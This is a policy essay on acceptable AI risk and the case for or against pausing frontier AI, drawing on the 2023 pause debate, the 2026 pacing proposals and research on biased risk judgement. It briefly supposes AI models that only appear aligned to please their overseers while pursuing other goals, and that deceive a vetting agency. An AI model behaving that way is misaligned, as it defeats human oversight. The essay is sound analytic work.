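AI companies have mostly avoided limits of this kind. They use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They see an advantage in choosing a limit before measuring the risk, since a company that has already built a system will be tempted to call its risk acceptable. A company that has to meet a limit, however, will also be tempted to produce a low estimate.

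Progress since then has been slow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem. It also criticises the inconsistent use of marginal risk, the extra risk a system adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' systems, fifty releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point could together raise the risk by five points, though each company would measure only a small increase. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

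Under a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the group's worked example, in which three companies racing at full speed face a 75% probability of catastrophe and the caps reduce it to about 40%. These figures are illustrative judgments rather than measurements, but no nuclear regulator would approve a scheme that left a 40% chance of disaster. The argument for the proposal is that the alternative is worse, not that it meets a fixed safety standard.

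The effect of a cap also depends on what it covers. US regulators once limited each of three dangers from a rocket launch to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Similarly, a separate cap for each AI company would allow total risk to grow with the number of companies.

A fixed safety standard would be difficult to enforce. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for leaving others to develop the measurement methods and define the thresholds. Until that is done, nobody could show whether a company met a limit of one in 100 million.

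### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. It sets no numerical threshold for either condition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

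A person could sign the statement with almost any estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 80% has an obvious reason to sign. Someone who puts it at 1% may notice that many scientists put it far higher, so the scientific consensus the statement requires does not exist, whatever the signatory privately believes. Someone who puts it at 0.001% may think that even so small a risk needs the public's permission. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, appealed to consent when he complained that AI developers had not been asking humanity "if this is OK".

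Other signatories see little to lose by waiting. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who both think that more limited AI tools can provide the benefits without superintelligence. If they are right, a prohibition might forgo only, say, 0.05 on a scale where catastrophe is a loss of 100. It would be worthwhile if it removed more than 0.05 percentage points of risk, which is possible even if the total risk is only 0.1%.

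A person's refusal to sign is equally weak evidence of their estimate. Amodei did not sign, although he has put his probability of catastrophe at 25%. Someone with a high estimate may refuse because they expect a prohibition to fail or to favour less careful developers.

The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording allows both readings because it does not define how broad the scientific consensus must be or how strong the public support must be. If a determined minority of scientists could block the consensus, the prohibition might never end, and a signatory who wanted only a delay would have supported a permanent ban on superintelligence.

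### What risk would the public accept?

Direct measurements of how much risk the public would accept are hard to find. The poll published with the Statement, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked 2,000 US adults about the conditions for developing advanced AI, but not what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed 1,452 British adults on the most likely causes of human extinction, which measures perceived danger rather than tolerance.

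The Bryson Gillette poll offers some hints. Of its respondents, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it. At least 24% must therefore have given both answers, and their decision may well depend on the odds. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop it. They may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or a risk worth taking. The poll gave no probability, so its results don't show which. The 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI may accept almost no risk, or may see no use for it.

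For other hazards, psychologists have measured tolerance more directly by asking people how risky each one is and how risky it should be. A similar survey on AI would need to state the outcome, the time span and the benefits, and should also ask how many deaths from delaying AI people would accept to avoid a given risk. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. The wording experiment by Karger and others gives some reason to share that doubt, because the form of the question greatly changed people's estimates of AI risk and could probably change their stated tolerance too. A survey should therefore ask the question in several forms before anyone writes the answer into law.

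## Whether a pause would reduce the risk

Someone who finds the present risk from AI intolerable may still oppose a pause, because a pause helps only if it makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose three people, G, H and J, all put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if development continues. They also agree that a pause would forgo benefits worth 2, on the scale where catastrophe is a loss of 100. They disagree only about how likely catastrophe would be with a pause.

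| Person | Risk without pause | Risk with pause | Pause effect | Net value of pausing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 6 | Pause |
| H | 20% | 20% | 0 | −2 | No pause |
| J | 20% | 23% | −3 points | −5 | No pause |

If these people learned that AI is more dangerous than they thought, their estimates of a pause's effect would differ more. If the risk without a pause were 40%, and each still expected a pause to change it by the same proportion as before, G would expect a pause to lower the risk by 16 percentage points and J would expect a pause to raise it by 6.

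Whether a pause would reduce the risk depends on which companies and countries would comply and what the others would do in the meantime. It also depends on how fast safety research would advance without stronger models to study, whether computing power accumulated during the pause would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, and whether the pause would end at a sensible time.

A disagreement about compliance could explain the whole table. Suppose all three think the risk would fall to 10% if every major developer complied, but rise to 25% if only the careful ones did, because careless developers would take the lead. If h is the probability that everyone complies, the risk with a pause is

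p₁ = 10% × h + 25% × (1 − h)

G's forecast of 12% then means G puts h at 87%, while H puts it at 33% and J at 13%. Each of them should support the pause if h is above 47%. Their dispute would be about diplomacy, and no experiment on an AI system could settle it.

J could also get to 23% by being certain that everyone would comply but expecting safety research to stall and a dangerous jump to follow. Examples of successful treaties might change J's mind if J doubts compliance, but would be irrelevant if J fears the jump.

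### Four kinds of pause

The Center for Effective Altruism's 2023 debate is the clearest real case of people who all took the danger seriously but disagreed about pausing. In his summary for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sorted the proposals into four kinds, alongside the option of not pausing.

| Kind | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for about six months, starting now | Little has changed by the end, except that rivals may have caught up |
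| Surgical pause | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | Nobody knows when that moment is or how long the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Work on frontier models stops until an agency exists to vet them | AI might deceive the agency, or do harm during testing |
| Total stop | Frontier development ends for as long as governments can enforce a ban | Better algorithms and chips eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers |

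The 2023 open letter asked for a simple pause of at least six months. Many of the participants had signed it, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for its proposal. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

In a surgical pause, the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause should last just under two years. A single leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement. Despite his warnings that a pause could backfire, Bostrom later gave much the same advice.

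David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, concluded from the debate that many opponents had attacked a version of the pause that its supporters did not want. He had in mind an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small or familiar systems. Alexander thought such an agency would probably be far too cautious, as he thinks regulators of drugs, housing and nuclear power have been. That much caution might still be worthwhile if AI threatened everyone's life, though it would not be if the only threat were more spam.

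### Why a pause might backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the debate's fullest case against pausing in her entry, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected the least careful people to be the least likely to comply. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent hardware abroad, and the least cautious researchers would work for foreign labs, often remotely. Governments outside the agreement would try to overtake those inside it. Legal labs would look for loopholes, such as building models that use fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more efficiently.

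How much a pause would reduce the risk is partly a question about arms control, and the participants read its history differently. Gerald Monroe thought a pause was impossible, citing the many countries that had built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied that treaties had kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, and that governments had successfully banned ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Neither ban required a great power to give up a weapon, so the nuclear treaties are the better guide, and their record is mixed. Monroe persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder than Manheim had thought, but not that it was nearly impossible.

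Belrose also argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. In her view, researchers who worked from theory before such models existed left the field with ideas that still confuse it. Daniel Filan answered that some early theory, including Bostrom's, had roughly described the direction that research later took. Others doubted the recent progress that she took as a sign of success, because a model trained to give polite answers might have learned only to please the people with power over it while pursuing other goals. Alexander added that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. If they were typical, a pause in 2023 would not have left researchers idle.

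Compute overhang is the worry that a pause would be followed by a sudden jump in the computing power used to train AI, because a ban on large training runs does not stop chips from improving. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, companies could train with four times as much after a four-year pause. They would make that increase all at once, without the chance to find and fix problems in intermediate models. A regulator could soften the jump by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. Belrose doubted that this would happen, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and governments would be under pressure to lift it quickly.

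Belrose opposed even a worldwide pause that everyone obeyed. She thought enforcing one would probably take a global government, and that if the effort succeeded it would bring a 30–40% chance of tyranny. She put the existential risk from a failure to align AI at only 1–2%. Even if a pause removed all of that risk, it would be worthwhile on her figures only if the tyranny were less than about a fifteenth as bad as the catastrophe the pause prevented. She regarded permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe too.

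Alexander thought this worry was silly because global treaties usually fail when governments don't sign or enforce them, and voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it reached their own laptops. But the worry has persisted. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier AI at an event in November, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a ban would need depends on what it covers, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than they can find a few researchers with a new algorithm.

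Matthew Barnett's entry, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, dealt with how a pause might end. Hardly anyone in the field had demanded strict and immediate regulation before 2022, but Barnett expected the demands to grow as AI improved, and thought they might one day include an indefinite pause. He cited temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the compute overhang, or require ever harsher international pressure to sustain. Alexander replied that California had practically stopped building houses without becoming a police state. Barnett answered that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, but an American ban on AI achieves little if someone can train the same model in Switzerland.

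wolajacy fears a different ending, in which the loss of investment brings on an "AI winter", a long slump with only better chips to move the field forward. Someone who wants decades for safety research might call that a success. Grace considers the harm from too much regulation tiny beside the harm from too little, so an unintended slowdown worries her much less.

After the debate, Manheim wrote that Belrose had convinced him that the vast majority of the differences were "predictive, rather than about values". He noticed that people optimistic about alignment opposed pausing, and he hoped evidence would eventually bring the two sides together.

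His observation also makes the debate harder to use as a test case. Belrose put the risk at 1–2% and Alexander put it at 20%, so they disagreed about the size of the risk as well as about pausing. Both disagreements can come from one belief, because someone who thinks alignment research is going well will expect AI to pose a small risk and extra time to remove little of it.

### Pausing alone and pausing by agreement

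In a later dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander has a supporter propose a pause that both China and the United States would join, while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. Many commenters on Astral Codex Ten called the opponent a straw man, and several raised objections to a joint pause. One objection was that China could use the pause to catch up in chipmaking and then start to cheat, unless the agreement also froze chip production.

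The United States might also cheat. One reader thought both governments would want an inspection system weak enough to evade. Research would then move into secret military projects. It might go more slowly there, without public use and outside ideas, but AI could still become more dangerous because safety researchers would have only old public models to study.

Some people defend a unilateral pause. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander criticised a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under this strategy, companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their worried employees should resign, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others race on. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the objection in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen.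 If it doesn't, he thinks survival may depend on careful companies being ahead, and they would lose their lead by stopping. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander names a pause among the most safety-minded companies as his second choice.

The fallback asks careful companies to widen their lead as much as they can, and to slow down only when AI is about to become truly dangerous. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this is the same as the openly nationalist plan for America to win the race. If careful companies bring the dangerous moment closer by racing towards it, they use up some of the time they hope to spend on safety. Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may never come, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects that reasonable versions of stopping and sounding the alarm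 would help even if the world has to fall back on careful companies.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version of the unilateral pause that avoids much of the danger. One company stops its capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses.

The figures used for G, H and J show how much that last condition matters. A pause that everyone joins lowers the risk by 10 points, and one that careless developers ignore raises it by 5. Leaving forgone benefits aside, a company should therefore stop for good only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the others will follow. If it would go back to work after a tenth of the time when the others don't follow, and would add only a tenth as much risk, a chance of about 5% is enough. J puts the chance at 13%, and so would expect an unconditional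 pause to add 3 points of risk and a conditional one to remove 0.9.

The conditional pause has more drawbacks than that suggests. A rival who knows that the pause will soon end unless others join has a reason to wait it out. Irving himself thinks it may be harder to get a company to promise a conditional pause than an unconditional one, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing.

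In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends a similar sequence for the United States. The country would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

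### How much time the 2026 proposals would buy

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools could make a future agreement easier to keep, so an employee could sign the letter without believing that a pause would help today.

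Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose had also argued that researchers need strong models, but had drawn the opposite conclusion. Both may have been right when they wrote. A person could have opposed a pause in 2023 and support one now without changing their values or their estimate of the danger.

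*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls a very substantial delay in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

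Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay according to Lifland (medians) | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
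| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in Lifland's column) | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work | 126 days |

A waiting period can gain more time than its own length because it applies again to each new AI model. The gain is limited because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week delay gains hardly anything because Anthropic's other research continues. The two sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their broad agreement does not confirm that the model is right. Lifland also suspects that the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low.

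None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the first essay as a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50, though he thinks the car needs to stop. After the second essay, he raised the 50 to 85.

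But a pause's effect depends on more than its length. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than a few days' delay. Lifland sees some value in practising waiting periods before the stakes rise. A short delay also gives up very little. If a year's pause removed 2 points of risk, and shorter pauses removed proportionally less, a delay of 2–3 days would remove 0.01 to 0.02 points and postpone AI's benefits by only those few days.

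The larger disagreement is about how much delay safety requires. Amodei says the leading US developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of China. A company that paused alone would lose its lead within months, and all the American companies together could pause for about a year at most. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei's first essay includes coordination with authoritarian governments as its third step, but Lifland finds little about it in the second essay.

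People also disagree about what should stop. The 2023 proposals mostly targeted large training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not go below the limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other forms of pacing, because companies could get around it. For instance, a developer might build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

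Christiano wants a halt to research on better algorithms, at least until companies can protect their models and secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Without a slowdown, he estimates a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

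Later in November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Both thought, for example, that America should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty. They differed mainly over whether AI will outdo every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

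That difference alone could reverse a verdict on pausing. Suppose a pause now would remove 8 points of risk if the explosion came soon, but none if it came much later, because the models researchers had studied would be obsolete by then. If the chance of an early explosion is 20%, a pause would remove an expected 1.6 points of risk, which is less than the 2 points of benefits forgone. If the chance is 50%, it would remove an expected 4 points. Someone with Erdil's forecast should therefore wait, and someone with Kokotajlo's should pause at once. The two also disagreed about how well to expect powerful AI to treat people.

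### Developers who warn and build

Amodei has put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and his company is among the leaders in building AI. A developer in this position may be willing to accept a large risk. He may want to take very little risk but believe that others would build the same systems less carefully. Or he may have too much money and influence at stake to stop.

Amodei's words do not suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. He denies that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The benefits also matter to him, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The 25% figure is compatible with "very small" if it includes the chance that people make the wrong choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On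 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei puts much more weight on what others would do. In his first essay, he writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In the second, he says Anthropic set out to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. He calls the method a "race to the top", in which competitors copy safe practices because those practices attract staff and customers.

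Closing Anthropic would be a form of pause, and it could raise or lower the risk. If the risk is 25% with Anthropic and would be 27% without it, even someone who refused to add any risk could run the company. The same person should close it if Anthropic speeds up the race so much that the risk would be only 23% without it. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

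Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so the behaviour of rivals cannot fully explain his position. Someone who built AI only because others would should welcome a pause that bound everyone. His position also rests partly on the benefits a pause would forgo and partly on his optimistic belief that people can build AI safely.

Self-interest is harder to detect, because a company that only wanted to keep building could make all the same arguments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but does not want the industry to police itself. A coordinated slowdown would suit a company in the lead, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. But a leading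 company that was sincere about the risk would also want coordination, because slowing down alone would let others take the lead.

Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The six-week delay is a recent example, though a small one if the estimate of 2–3 days is about right. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be stronger evidence.

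On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to go faster, so signing it is weak evidence of how dangerous someone thinks AI is.

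In his second essay, published twelve days later, Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He still says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but this leaves the decision to the company whose judgement the signatories distrust.

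## How values can enter a probability estimate

The rule for judging a pause assumes that people get their probabilities from evidence, and that their values affect only how they weigh the loss from catastrophe and the benefits forgone by pausing. If their values also affect their probabilities, those values count twice.

Suppose that K thinks a pause would remove a fifth of the risk and forgo benefits worth 3, on a scale where the harm being risked counts as 100. If K assesses the evidence impartially and puts the risk at 20%, the pause reduces expected harm by 4 and is worthwhile. If K's enthusiasm for AI lowers that estimate to 10%, the reduction is only 2 and K should oppose the pause. K's enthusiasm has then been counted twice, because K had already allowed for it in setting the benefits at 3.

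Not every influence of values on a probability is a mistake like K's. Some philosophers think that a careful scientist cannot avoid such influence.

### Liking a technology

In 1994, the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that people who liked an activity or technology tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Yet in the real world, high risks probably go with high benefits, because people seldom accept anything both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic linked both ratings to a person's general feeling about the technology. Psychologists now call relying on such feelings to make judgments the affect heuristic.

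Another possible explanation for the pattern was that people asked about risk had subtracted the benefits and given a net figure. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues described two experiments that tested the role of feelings. In one, 54 Australian students rated 23 items such as cars and pesticides. About half had only five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on their feelings. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others.

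In the other experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage mentioned no benefits.

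Many students did not respond this way. The passages changed the rating they were meant to change only about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases and in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much each kind of passage changed the rating it did not discuss.

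| What people read | Average change in the other rating, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks fell by 0.14 |

The last result does not fit the theory, which predicts that a less useful technology will seem more dangerous. If people react to AI in the same way, promises of medical cures will make it seem safer, but complaints that it is overhyped will not make it seem riskier. We cannot convert a change of 0.62 on this scale into percentage points of p(doom).

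It is also uncertain how much of this is due to feelings. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings cause the effect. Correlations between average ratings also make the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit look stronger than it is in most individuals. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* reports a correlation of −0.85 between average risk and benefit ratings, but warns against drawing strong conclusions about individuals from it. Among the unhurried Australian students, the correlation between average ratings was −0.62 excluding two extreme items, but the typical student's own ratings had a correlation of only −0.33.

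Lowering one's estimate of AI risk because of good news about AI's benefits is usually a mistake, and such news may even be a reason to raise the estimate. News that AI will soon cure cancer suggests that AI will soon be very capable, and a more capable AI could do more harm. The exception is a benefit that reduces the danger itself. For example, learning that AI is good at safety research is a reason to lower the estimate.

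### Moral judgements and beliefs about consequences

A person can object to gambling with other people's lives whatever the odds, but people with strong moral views about an act tend to have matching beliefs about its effects. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education. They asked how wrong each was regardless of its consequences, and then what consequences people expected. On all four issues, the more inherently wrong people thought a policy was, the fewer benefits and the more harm they expected from it.

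They found the same pattern in an invented dilemma, in which pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several people. People who thought it was wrong to push him thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley than others did.

These answers might only show that people judge acts by their consequences. For example, someone may call the death penalty wrong because she thinks it does not deter crime. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes an experiment designed to rule this out. Participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful executions or any other consequence. The essays changed people's moral opinions, and their factual beliefs changed too. Those who came to see the death penalty as more immoral also came to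 think that it prevented less crime and that innocent people were more likely to be executed. According to the theory of moral coherence, this happens because people want to avoid believing that the right act has bad results.

*Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that measured a similar effect in a representative US sample. About 760 people read six factual claims on subjects such as migration and abortion and judged how likely each was to be true. Half had first given their moral opinions on the same subjects. Answering the moral questions first barely changed the overall spread of beliefs, but it widened the gap between left and right from 0.27 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. People on the right moved by about 0.12 points, and people on the left by about 0.08 points in the opposite direction.

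Being asked about their moral opinions gave these people no evidence about migration that could justify the change. But they may have been reporting what they thought their side believed rather than their own beliefs. Barron and colleagues also tested whether money had a similar effect, by telling some participants in advance that they would be asked to donate to related charities. Those participants' beliefs did not shift towards excuses for keeping the money. But each donation decision involved only $3, so we can learn little from this about an AI executive with a fortune in company shares.

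In a dispute over pausing AI, moral coherence would bring people's factual beliefs into line with their moral views. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble on AI would come to believe that the risk is high, the benefits are modest and a pause would work. Someone who thinks it wrong to withhold cures from dying people would come to believe the opposite on all three. The evidence might support the same side on every question, so a person whose beliefs line up this way is not necessarily biased. But a person who believes that the risk is high, the benefits are enormous and a pause would be useless has probably not adopted those beliefs to make the decision comfortable.

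Letting a moral judgement change a forecast in this way is an error if the forecast is supposed to reflect the evidence, but many people do not see it as one. According to *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence does not support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. Someone might similarly feel a duty to believe that humanity will survive. That loyalty may be admirable, but it makes the person's p(doom) useless to anyone who wants to know the risk. The person may also be too confident in their estimate, since Cao (2026) found that moral conviction raises people's confidence in their factual judgements without making those judgements more accurate.

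### Group values

A person's friends and colleagues can strengthen these beliefs. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto propose that people first see an issue in moral terms, then find factual justifications for their moral view, and then have that view reinforced by their group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan leads research on cultural cognition, which he defines in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* as people's tendency to fit their assessments of risk and related facts to their group's values.

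Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expect hierarchical individualists to play down the dangers of industry, because acknowledging those dangers would invite restrictions on commerce. They expect egalitarian communitarians, who are more suspicious of commerce, to take the dangers seriously.

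A 2009 experiment on nanotechnology with more than 1,800 Americans is a useful comparison for AI because few of the participants knew much about the technology. Among those who received no information, the two cultural groups had similar views on whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read a short, balanced account of both, one group was more favorable than its uninformed members and the other was less favorable, leaving the groups more than 60 percentage points apart.

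A 2012 study by the same researchers surveyed 1,540 American adults about climate change. Science literacy had almost no overall relationship with concern (a correlation of −0.05), and the cultural groups were furthest apart among the people who were best with science and numbers. If the disagreement came from ignorance, those people should have agreed more. Kahan's explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at interpreting ambiguous evidence in their group's favour. If he is right, the technical ability of people who debate p(doom) does not protect them from bias and may make it worse.

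Kahan and colleagues supported that last claim with an experiment in which 1,111 people interpreted data on gun control, and those who were good with numbers showed more political bias. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported finding no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had earlier objected that cultural worldviews, measured with an older set of questions, usually explained only about 5–10% of the variation in perceived risk. So group values are associated with perceived risk, but often only modestly, and it is doubtful that numerical skill makes the bias worse.

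Cultural cognition is less clearly an error. Nobody can check every claim personally, and relying on people one trusts is an ordinary way to learn. Two groups that trust different experts will reach different conclusions even if nobody is reasoning from wishes. Kahan has also argued that an individual can sensibly share the group's view, since one voter's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but the voter could lose friends over it. Kahan's argument does not work for a regulator or the head of an AI company, whose beliefs affect what happens.

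Agreement on p(doom) is also less informative when people in a group influence each other's estimates, just as agreement among language models is when their training data overlaps. This applies to communities of AI enthusiasts as much as to those of AI safety researchers.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements even when they reason perfectly. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner pointed out that we want much more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

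His argument fits into a short formula. Let p be the probability that an AI system is dangerous, C the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and c the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost if p × C is less than (1 − p) × c, or

p < c/(C + c)

If wrongly calling the system safe is 9 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe must be below 10% to justify calling it safe. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability must be below 1%. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree about whether to call the system safe without either making an error, because their values affect what they are willing to say but not the probability.

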